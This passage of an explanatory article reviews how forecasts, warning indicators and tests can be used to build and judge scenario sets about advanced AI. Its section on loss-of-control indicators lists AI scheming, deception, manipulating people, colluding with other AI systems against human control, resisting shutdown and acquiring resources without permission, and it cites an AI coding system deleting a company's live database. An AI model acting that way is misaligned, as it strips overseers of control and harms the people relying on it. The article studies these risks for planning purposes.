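Another approach is to forecast some of the events in the scenarios without assigning probabilities to the scenarios themselves. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technology, did this with "AI Pathways", a pair of scenarios by Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers. In the first, people get many of the benefits of advanced AI from powerful tools with little ability to act on their own. The second is about "d/acc" (decentralized, democratic and defensive acceleration), where many separate groups develop technology and prioritize protection against threats.

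Petrini and Erkers interviewed experts and revised the scenarios after several rounds of comments. The institute then worked with Metaculus, a website where people post and score forecasts, to turn important milestones from each scenario into questions. It offered $5,000 in prizes for the eight people who wrote the best comments, rewarding reasoning rather than accuracy, which makes sense for milestones that nobody can score for years.

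A scenario can be no more likely than any milestone it requires. If a scenario can't happen without a certain treaty, and forecasters give the treaty a 30 per cent chance, the scenario is at most 30 per cent likely. It could be far less likely, because the treaty might also be signed in many other futures. The two pathways can occur together, since many separate groups could all be using AI tools of limited independence. Adding the pathways' probabilities would count those futures twice.

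### Forecasts of catastrophe

The largest attempts to put probabilities on the worst outcomes come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions. In 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters (people with an excellent record on short-term questions) spent months trying to persuade one another. At the end, the median specialist gave human extinction by 2100 a 6 per cent chance and the median superforecaster 1 per cent. Sarma and colleagues take the lasting disagreement as a sign that skill at short-term forecasting may not carry over to unprecedented events.

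The Forecasting Research Institute now also surveys a panel of AI experts repeatedly. According to its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), experts put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.3 per cent by 2030 and 2 per cent by 2050. That is somewhat less than 0.1 per cent a year both before and after 2030, which is surprisingly steady if AI keeps becoming more capable. The article also says that Dario Amodei has put the chance of human extinction within the next few decades at 25 per cent. Extinction is only one kind of catastrophe, so the gap between Amodei and the experts is wider than these figures suggest.

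There is some evidence about whose forecasts to trust, but only for shorter periods. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the previous 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, who were among the most cautious, underestimated its speed. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. This is evidence against relying on superforecasters to predict the speed of AI progress. It is little evidence about the accuracy of their estimates of catastrophe, because someone can expect fast progress and still think it will go well.

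In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began asking AI models for the same kind of forecast every week. Its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes how each model searches the web, reads sources and submits probabilities with a short explanation. The models also estimate how the risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. These conditional forecasts are the kind needed to assign weights to classes of futures.

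Nobody yet knows how good forecasts that depend on a scenario are. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election, but lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges. An example of a conditional question is how the chance of a stock market crash would change if a certain party won. If that party loses, nobody can score the forecast, so forecasts that depend on unlikely scenarios will almost never be scored.

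Conditional forecasts can also mislead people choosing a policy. Suppose an alarming AI accident has an even chance of happening. After an accident, governments pause AI development 80 per cent of the time, and the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent with a pause and 20 per cent without. If no accident happens, they pause 10 per cent of the time, and the risk is 1 per cent with a pause and 2 per cent without. A pause halves the risk in both cases. But the correct overall forecast is a 9 per cent chance of catastrophe if governments pause and about 5 per cent if they don't, because most pauses follow an accident. To find out whether a pause helps, officials need to ask how pausing would change the risk in otherwise identical circumstances.

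### Using forecasts to choose scenarios

Sarma and colleagues reviewed forecasts of artificial general intelligence for RAND in early 2026. The surveys they cite are now out of date, but they show how quickly opinion has changed.

| Forecast | Earlier median | Later median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers: machines outperform people at every task | 2060 (2022 survey) | 2047 (2023 survey) |
| AI researchers: full automation of labour | 2164 (2022 survey) | 2116 (2023 survey) |
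| Metaculus: general AI by the site's own criteria | About 2070 (in 2020) | About 2033 (early 2026) |
| AI Futures Project: AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | December 2030 for Kokotajlo, January 2035 for Lifland (January 2026) | No single date, but a 35–65% chance before 2028 without a deliberate slowdown (November 2026) |

In the first row, the expected date moved 13 years closer in a single year. In the 2023 survey, researchers expected full automation 69 years after machines outperform people at every task. Part of that gap could be the time it takes to adopt new technology, but Sarma and colleagues also blame the wording of the questions. They consider the general shift toward earlier dates fairly robust because it appears across different methods, but they rate specific dates as low in robustness.

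They therefore advise planners to use forecasts to structure scenarios rather than build a plan around one date. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. They look for events that are plausible, serious and hard to handle, especially those nobody has prepared for. Similarly, forecasts of very capable AI before 2028 are a good reason to include an early arrival in a scenario set, even if most planners expect it later. Some measures, such as hiring people who can test AI systems, are worthwhile whenever it arrives.

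A planner could justify almost any spending by pointing to a merely plausible catastrophe. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge this objection, and add that hasty regulation can favour large companies and prevent useful research. Planners still need probabilities, even rough ones, to weigh these drawbacks against the benefits.

They also call the difference between AI arriving in 2027 and in 2030 "a distinction of limited operational consequence". That is true when deciding whether to prepare at all, but three years could easily determine whether a law takes effect in time.

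### Choosing warning indicators

Sarma and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which events should make planners reconsider their assumptions. Their two examples are AI completing several-week software projects on its own and AI automating more than half of AI research. If either happened, scenarios in which advanced AI arrives late would need revising.

Events like these are warning indicators, and a good one is much more likely in some scenarios than in others. In the invented example with three classes, suppose the chance that AI completes such projects by a certain date is 10 per cent with slow progress, 30 per cent with steady progress and 90 per cent with fast progress. Multiplying each figure by the chance of its class gives 3, 15 and 18 per cent, so the overall chance of the event is 36 per cent. If the event happens, the chance of fast progress rises from 20 per cent to 18/36,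 or 50 per cent. With the new weights, the chance of losing control rises from 8.8 to about 17 per cent. If the deadline passes without the event, the chance of losing control falls to about 4 per cent.

Suppose record spending on data centres has an 80 per cent chance of occurring if progress is slow, 85 per cent if it is steady and 90 per cent if it is fast. Seeing such spending would raise the chance of fast progress only from 20 to about 21 per cent, so it is nearly useless as an indicator.

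An indicator also has to appear early enough for people to act on it. In April 2026, Kokotajlo estimated that the length of software tasks AI can complete was doubling every four months, according to the AI Futures Project. At that rate, it grows 64-fold in two years. Suppose a government needs two years to pass a law and wants it in place before AI can complete tasks that take a person 80 hours, or two working weeks. It would need to start when AI can complete tasks that take about an hour and a quarter (80/64 hours). METR had already measured 12 hours in February 2026, well past that point.

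The definition must also be clear. AI has already rewritten a 500,000-line program in under two weeks. This counts as a project of several weeks if the measure is how long people would have needed, but not if it is how long the AI took. Planners who leave this open will probably argue about it just when they need to act.

Many of the most informative measurements come from inside AI companies. Sarma and colleagues consider the automation of AI research the most relevant sign of rapid progress, but note that companies may not want to share data on it with competitors or regulators. Results from public tests are easier to see, but developers can train their systems specifically to do well on those tests. Because each indicator is imperfect, tracking several is safer than relying on one.

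Indicators can also track loss of control directly. Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* borrows a method from intelligence agencies, which distinguish an indicator, a sign that could point to a threat, from an indication, documented evidence that the sign has appeared. The institute, an American think tank, proposes seven indicators:

- Scheming, or secretly pursuing goals that conflict with those of the operators.
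- Manipulating people, or working with other AI systems to get round human control.
- Deception.
- Resisting shutdown or correction.
- Acquiring resources without permission.
- Competently pursuing a goal that its developers did not intend.
- Drifting away from intended behaviour over time.

It combines these with warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 0 there are no signs, and at level 1 they appear only in research. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in systems that people are using, and level 3 requires a consistent pattern of them. Level 4 includes widespread incidents, deliberate concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, people can no longer correct the systems, and the harm is large-scale.

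The levels mix how common incidents are with how serious they are, so one event can fit two of them. In 2025, an AI coding system deleted a company's live database. The incident was isolated, which suggests level 2, but it did measurable harm, which suggests level 4. Separate scales for frequency and severity would avoid this.

The institute also reports that all seven indicators have already appeared in some form, so seeing one again is weak evidence of which scenario the world is heading for. Planners would learn more from tracking rates, such as how often AI systems resist shutdown per million tasks, and comparing them with a threshold set in advance.

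All seven also concern the behaviour of AI systems, so they could miss a passive loss of control to obedient systems. Detecting that would require watching people instead, for example by measuring how often managers overrule an AI system's advice and whether staff could still do the work if the system were switched off.

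## Testing a finished set

A scenario set can fail if it leaves out the future that arrives, contradicts itself, or does not make its users better prepared. A common objection is that scenarios cannot fail, because their makers call every one possible and give none a probability. This is largely true of a single scenario, but not of a set.

A fair test of a scenario set has to consider how much the set rules out as well as what it includes. Otherwise, builders could make sure of passing by including almost every possible future. A set about possible wars that contains a war between every pair of countries will include every war that breaks out, but nobody will learn anything from it.

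### Eight tests for a reader

| Test | What to do | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Think of futures that would ruin your plan and look for them in the set | A plausible one is missing |
| Distinctness | Compare how each pair of scenarios ends and what each would require of you | Two of them call for the same preparations for the same reasons |
| Consistency | Check the arithmetic and the order of events | One figure or event makes another impossible |
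| Traceable choices | Follow the builders' steps from their first list of factors to the final set | You can't find out why they dropped a future, or their rules produce a different set |
| Agreement between scorers | Look for scores from people who worked separately | Only one person or AI model did the scoring, or the scorers agree little more than chance would produce |
| Exclusions | List what the opening assumptions rule out | They rule out an outcome you care about |
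| Factors that move together | Sort the scenarios by two factors at a time | Two factors always rise or fall together, and the builders don't explain why |
| Names | Replace the names with letters and ask people which future they prefer | Their answers change when they see the names |

The coverage test works best if the reader starts from the plan rather than the scenario set. RAND's researchers did this when they used a computer to search for futures in which their own best policy would fail.

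If the builders scored their scenarios on a set of factors, adding up the differences between two scenarios' scores gives a rough measure of how distinct they are. The UK government's 2026 set on AI scores six factors from 1 to 5, so two scenarios can be at most 24 points apart. "Slow Burn" and "Take-Off" are 17 points apart, while the closest pair, "Transformation Economy" and "Take-Off", are 8 points apart. This measure weights every factor equally, but some factors may matter more to a particular reader.

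Arithmetic can expose inconsistencies that a reader of the story would miss. For example, the Dyson sphere in "Deus Ex Machina" doesn't fit the scenario's own energy figures.

Agreement between scorers is easy to overrate. Suppose two people each judge whether 100 pairs of factor values are consistent. Each says yes to 80 pairs, and they give the same answer on 80. If they had answered at random in the same proportions, they would still have agreed on about 68, because 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

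κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Scenarios in Computing Research*, used kappa when choosing papers for a review of how computer scientists use scenarios. Two of them screened abstracts in batches of 50 until their kappa reached 0.94, and one then screened the remaining 355 alone. Builders with a large grid could check their consistency scores in the same way. The Cascade Institute instead reported that 40 per cent of Claude's scores were identical to its team's. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many matches chance would produce, which could be many if most scores were zero.

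Testing the UK's 2026 set for factors that move together reveals a problem. The two scenarios with the greatest job losses also have the lowest possible score for global cooperation, so officials can't use the set to explore how a retraining scheme would work if job losses were high and countries cooperated well. The Government Office for Science lists the links it expects between its factors, and none directly connects job losses with cooperation.

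Separating factors doesn't take many scenarios. With three yes-or-no factors, four scenarios can show every combination of any two: no-no-no, no-yes-yes, yes-no-yes and yes-yes-no. Doing the same for six such factors takes at least six scenarios, one more than the UK set has. Builders may have good reasons to leave out a combination, but they should state those reasons.

A set can pass all eight tests and still reflect its makers' interests. Barnett and colleagues quote the researcher Cynthia Selin, who wrote that scenarios are "always selective and political" even when their makers aim to be objective. The tests for exclusions and names can reveal some of this selection, but only if the reader notices what is missing.

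### What changed between the two UK sets

In 2023 and again in 2026, the UK government wrote scenarios for AI in 2030, so readers can see which parts of the first set it no longer accepted three years later. The Government Office for Science published a comparison of the two sets.

| 2023 scenario | Closest 2026 scenario | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | Adoption falls from 2 to 1, and access to AI rises |
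| AI "Wild West" | Open Frontier | Capability falls from 3 to 1, and the story gives more attention to benefits |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Adoption rises from 3 to 5 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge, merged with Unpredictable Advanced AI | Take-Off | Safety falls from 4 to 1, and cooperation falls from 2 to 1 |
| None | Augmented Growth | New |

Some of the changes reflect what happened in between. ChatGPT's weekly users rose from roughly 200 million in mid-2024 to about 800 million in late 2025, and the largest technology companies more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a system that it had trained at a fraction of the cost of its Western competitors' systems.

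The least disruptive future now contains much more capable AI. In the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, that future was "AI Disappoints", in which AI has improved only "somewhat" since the early 2020s. In "Slow Burn", its newer counterpart, AI writes nearly all code by 2030 and outperforms experts in cybersecurity. The Office now considers it unlikely that AI will conclusively disappoint. Capability scores are relative to what seems plausible by 2030, so a score can fall from 3 to 1 while AI gets better, and scores from the two sets are not on the same scale.

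Other changes correct faults that a careful reader could have found in 2023. "AI Disrupts the Workforce" was inconsistent because it combined widespread job losses with only moderate use of AI. Many firms would have to adopt AI to cause such losses, so the Office raised the scenario's adoption score. The Office also merged two scenarios that were not distinct enough. Both were partly about AI systems pursuing goals that their developers did not intend, but one scored 4 for safety and the other 1, which hid the overlap.

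The new names are more neutral. "AI Disappoints" describes slow progress from the point of view of someone who wanted fast progress, but an accountant who keeps her job might not be disappointed. "Wild West" suggests lawlessness, while "Open Frontier" also allows for the benefits of cheap and widely available AI. "Augmented Growth" still sounds like good news, but the Office says it added this scenario to balance risks with opportunities.

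The 2026 set has a small traceability failure. In the comparison, the access score for "Slow Burn" has risen from 1 to 2, but in the scenario itself the score is 3. The chart descriptions also differ from the scores in places. For instance, security in "Slow Burn" is around 5 in the chart description but 4 in the text.

Coverage may be a more serious problem. In "Take-Off", the fastest scenario, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029. Five months after the set appeared, the AI Futures Project forecast that this could well happen before 2028 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. If it does, events will be at least a year ahead of every scenario in the set. Officials who want to prepare for that could use earlier dates in "Take-Off", but they would also have to shorten the time the government has for each of its responses.

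### Polyscene: a set as a problem of diversity

A computer can apply some of these tests while it builds the set. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) treats scenario planning as a diversity problem, where the aim is to find every different outcome events could lead to and tell one story for each.

An analyst first describes the events that could happen, what must be true before each one and what it would change. The analyst also lists what each actor wants, which critical uncertainties set the scenarios apart, and what people currently expect. A limit on the number of events keeps the search manageable. The program then looks for stories that satisfy four rules:

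- Plausible: every action serves the actor's aims, responds to another actor or prepares for something that does, and the events form one connected story.
- Consistent: no two conditions that exclude each other hold at the same time.
- Relevant: something that the user cares about has changed by the end.
- Challenging: the outcome differs from what people expect.

A fifth rule applies to the whole set, and requires every story to end differently from the others on at least one critical uncertainty.

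Abdelwahed and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified version of Shell's position in 1972. The critical uncertainties are whether the oil exporters' cartel stays united and whether war breaks out in the Middle East. When each story is limited to three events, the program finds two stories. In the first, war breaks out, an importing country resupplies its ally, and the cartel imposes an embargo. In the second, the cartel splits and the importer's economy grows. The program rejects a longer story in which the cartel imposes an embargo and then splits while the embargo continues, because a divided cartel could not enforce it. A reader can check a written scenario the same way, by asking whether its conditions hold throughout the story and not just at the end.

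The researchers then tried a harder case. They used data from news reports to describe relations between China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States on 1 January 2021, and allowed five events per story. These six countries form 15 pairs, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible combinations of wars. The program found that eight of them were reachable. Those eight include wars between five pairs of countries. Three of the five pairs went to war by the start of 2026: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. The other two pairs (Iran and Ukraine, and Russia and the United States) did not, and neither did any pair outside the five.

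That looks impressive. Someone who picked five of the 15 pairs at random would have had only about a 2 per cent chance of including all three wars:

5/15 × 4/14 × 3/13 ≈ 0.02

But picking at random is a low standard. The news data already showed Iran as hostile to Israel and the United States in January 2021, and an informed analyst might well have named the same pairs. Abdelwahed and colleagues also chose the countries and wrote the model's rules after the wars had happened, though they limited the benefit of hindsight by setting their thresholds using data from 2020. When checking the results, they counted a two-day exchange of strikes as a war, although a war in the program's starting data required at least 280 uses of force by each side in a week.

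Some of the program's stories reached the right outcome through the wrong events. In its account of the war in Ukraine, Ukraine asks Iran for support and then threatens Russia before Russia attacks. In reality, Iran supplied Russia with drones. In the story that ends with only Iran and the United States at war, Iran strikes first. In June 2025, the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites and Iran responded. A diplomat trying to prevent either war would have learned little from these stories. The program keeps only one story for each outcome, so it discards other routes to the same war that might require different precautions.

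The set has two large gaps. For a few days in June 2025, all three wars were under way at once, but none of the eight outcomes contains all three because the limit of five events is too low to start them all. Raising the limit to seven increases the number of outcomes to eleven but requires more computing. The set also has no future in which all six countries stay at peace with one another. Peace was the expected outcome, so it was excluded under the rule that every scenario must be challenging. A company that used only this set could not test whether its preparations for war would waste money if peace held.

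Abdelwahed and colleagues also tested disruptions to shipping. Their set for the Suez Canal includes the diversion of container ships away from the Red Sea that began in December 2023, but not the factory stoppages that followed in January 2024. It also includes the blockage of the canal in March 2021, but they don't count this as a success because they had used that event to set the model's thresholds.

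The program's main advantage is that it makes gaps easier to trace. If a future is missing, a reader can find out whether the analyst left out an event, a rule excluded that future or the limit was too low. In a set from a workshop, a future may be missing because nobody thought of it. But the program can only use events the analyst has described, so it still depends on the imagination of one person or team.

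### How earlier work has turned out

Few long-range scenarios are old enough to check, and most of the evidence concerns the forecasts and projections that came with them.

Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's *The Year 2000* listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. In 2002, Richard Albright reported that a panel had judged fewer than half of them to have arrived on time. About 80 per cent of those in computing and communications had, but in every other field the figure was below 50 per cent. By the standards of forecasting, Kahn and Wiener were overconfident, since most things that someone calls very likely should happen. They probably did well in computing because the cost of processing and storing information kept falling for decades. People in 1967 could not easily have known which trends would last that long.

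Researchers have compared World3, the model behind *The Limits to Growth*, with several decades of data. In 2008 Graham Turner found that data from 1970 to 2000 matched the standard run better than either of two runs with new technology or deliberate limits on growth. In 2021 Gaya Herrington compared more recent data with four runs from a later version of the model. The closest matches were a run with twice as many resources, which ends in collapse, and one with rapid technological progress, which has a much milder decline.

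These comparisons give little evidence about whether a collapse is coming, because the runs had barely diverged by 2020 and the same data can fit both a run that ends badly and one that ends fairly well. The defence of RCP8.5 had the same weakness, since it relied on the first fifteen years of a pathway to 2100. The comparisons do count against the claim that World3 was obviously wrong from the start. The standard run's collapse comes in the twenty-first century, although critics often treated World3 as a failed prediction of disaster in the twentieth.

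The best evidence about long-range forecasting comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who asked experts in 1988 and 1997 how likely it was that countries would acquire nuclear weapons or that borders would change over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. He and three colleagues published the results in 2023. Both subjects change slowly, which gave the forecasters a fair chance. Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on borders, where expertise had given no advantage in the short term.

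To apply this result when deciding which experts to trust on a long-range question, a reader could first check whether specialists in that subject forecast better than other people over five years. This is difficult for advanced AI because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, the field has too few forecasts with known outcomes to show whose probabilities are reliable.

Daniel Kokotajlo's "What 2026 Looks Like", published in August 2021, is the best-known success among detailed stories about AI. More than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo described AI assistants in common use, training runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars and American restrictions on chip exports. Some of the story was wrong. He expected AI to match human experts at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but a system from Meta was already playing at a high level in 2022. He also expected propaganda to divide the internet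 into separate territories, which has happened much less than he described.

One successful story is weak evidence that the method works. In 2021, many people wrote about the future of AI, and readers remember this account because it proved accurate. A fair test would use a collection of such stories, chosen before anyone knew the results.

"AI 2027", which Kokotajlo wrote with others, is a second test of the same author. Its team later estimated that events in 2025 moved at about 75 per cent of the story's pace, so a year in the story would take about 16 months in reality. This is fairly accurate for such a detailed story, but the team graded its own work, and 2025 was the easiest part to forecast. The parts about machines with hidden goals and a loss of human control remain untested.

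### How scenarios affect judgement

Even a well-made set can mislead its readers, as the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman showed in experiments published in 1983. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, they asked 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, about events in the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations, and their average answer was 0.14 per cent. Another group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. Their average was 0.47 per cent, although the two events together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone.

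Tversky and Kahneman found the same pattern with 245 Canadian students. Those asked about a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people gave it a 2.2 per cent chance on average. Those asked about such a flood caused by an earthquake in California gave it 3.1 per cent. The psychologists suggest that when people read about a cause and an effect, they naturally think about how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred. That likelihood is usually higher than the chance of both happening, so it raises their estimate.

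People make this error, known as the conjunction fallacy, much less often when they get a little help. In another experiment, students estimated the percentage of men in a health survey who had had a heart attack, and the percentage who were both over 55 and had had one.

| How Tversky and Kahneman asked the question | Students who made the error |
|---|---|
| As percentages | 65% |
| As percentages, with a question about the share of men over 55 first | 31% |
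| As numbers out of 100 men | 25% |
| As numbers out of 100 men, with a question about the number over 55 first | 11% |

Readers of a scenario can estimate the likelihood of each main event separately rather than asking how likely the whole story feels. They can then imagine 100 possible futures and count how many would contain all of those events.

Some psychologists deny that such answers are errors. Gigerenzer (1991), in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, argues that probability theory applies differently to single events and to frequencies, and that most of the supposed errors do not violate the theory. This argument fits the finding that people do better when they count men out of 100. But the first version of the health question also asked about a frequency, the percentage of men in a survey, and 65 per cent of the students still gave an impossible pair of answers. Whether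 or not such answers count as errors, a planner who used the Istanbul estimates would prepare more for an invasion followed by a diplomatic break than for a diplomatic break from any cause.

Experts can also overestimate a range of outcomes after imagining each one in detail. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock describes exercises in which experts considered possible futures for Canada, including the secession of Quebec, and for Japan. After they worked through specific scenarios for each possibility, their probabilities added up to more than 100 per cent. The effect was strongest among open-minded experts who drew on many ideas, the same people who usually made better forecasts. They could think of more ways for each outcome to happen, so more outcomes seemed likely.

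A simple precaution is to check that the probabilities add up. Suppose an expert puts the chance of a country breaking up at 20 per cent, then reads three stories of how it could happen and gives each a 15 per cent chance. Unless the stories overlap, these figures imply that the chance of a break-up is at least 45 per cent. The expert should either lower the three figures or explain what new information justifies the change. A story counts as new information only if it contains a fact or mechanism that the expert had not considered.

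Scenarios may still help with overconfidence. In 1993 the management researcher Paul Schoemaker argued that scenarios use one bias to offset another, because a vivid story makes people take seriously a future they would otherwise dismiss. He tested this with business students, who forecast figures such as profit margins and gave a range they expected to contain the true value. Their ranges became wider after they had worked with scenarios. This could well be an improvement, since Moore and Healy report that the ranges people are 90 per cent sure of contain the right answer less than half the time.

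Wider ranges are not always better, however, because an infinitely wide one would never be wrong but would be useless. Schoemaker's experiment also had no control group, so the students might have widened their ranges only because they were answering a second time. In 1996 Kuhn and Sniezek used a control group and found the opposite effect. Psychology students who read scenarios about topics such as world population became more confident in their forecasts than students who read none. The results may differ because Schoemaker's business students chose subjects they knew well. Neither experiment shows whether scenarios made forecasts more accurate.

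### Do scenarios improve decisions?

The experiments by Schoemaker and by Kuhn and Sniezek tested students, but senior managers and officials are the main users of scenarios. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues therefore tested experts who were advising American transport agencies on real investments over the next 30 years (*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, 2014). The researchers held three one-day workshops using scenarios about the future of freight. Before seeing any scenario, the experts recommended for or against investments such as roads, railways and ports. They then split into groups, each working on one scenario, and finally discussed all the scenarios together.

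In the second workshop, at a port, experts changed 69.5 per cent of their 285 judgements after considering several scenarios. Their average confidence barely changed, from 81.1 per cent before to 81.4 per cent after, because some judgements became firmer and others weaker.

The order in which people read scenarios may also matter. The researchers randomly assigned experts at the port to scenarios, keeping the mix of people similar across groups. After working on a single scenario, the experts tended to shift their opinions towards the investments that suited it. When they changed their view of a useful investment, it became more favourable in 63 per cent of cases, compared with 47 per cent for all investments. When they changed their view of a wasteful investment, it became less favourable in 69 per cent of cases. Someone who reads only the most dramatic scenario in a set may therefore plan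 only for that future.

Scenarios had less effect on people who were already certain. After one scenario, experts at the port changed 71 per cent of all their judgements, but only 37 per cent of those they had called certain. This is a problem for the idea that scenarios overturn fixed assumptions, as Pierre Wack wanted them to at Shell. Part of the difference may come from how certainty was measured, because an expert who is already completely certain can't become more so.

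The third workshop produced the clearest change in decisions. For 13 types of infrastructure, its 27 experts chose between funding specific projects (the least flexible option) and three increasingly flexible ways of investing. After the experts saw several scenarios, the share of choices for specific projects fell from 65 to 50 per cent, and the share for the second most flexible option rose from 12 to 23 per cent.

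Scenario planners usually hope for more flexibility, which isn't always the better choice because keeping options open can cost money and delay repairs that are needed in every future. The workshops also had no control group, because the agencies wanted advice from everyone. A day of discussion without scenarios might have had a similar effect, and the questionnaire indicated which options were more flexible. The experts would not have to answer for the results, and nobody checked whether their new preferences lasted.

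Before running their own study, Phadnis and colleagues searched the literature and found only three experiments on whether scenarios influence managers' judgement, all with students. Two were those of Schoemaker and of Kuhn and Sniezek. In the third, from 2013, Meissner and Wulf found that scenarios made people less sensitive to how a choice was worded. The participants also rated their own decisions as better, which is weak evidence that the decisions were better. In 2026, Abdelwahed and colleagues still described the evidence that scenario planning reduces bias as mixed.

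Evidence from companies is weaker still, though there are many cases to study. By 1981, 38 per cent of the 1,000 largest American companies reported using scenarios. A 2001 study found that companies that used scenarios grew faster and made higher profits. But successful companies can more easily afford a planning department, so their success may have led them to use scenarios, rather than the other way round. To test this, researchers could offer scenario workshops to a large number of similar firms or agencies, choose at random which ones go first, and compare the two groups' decisions before the second group takes part.
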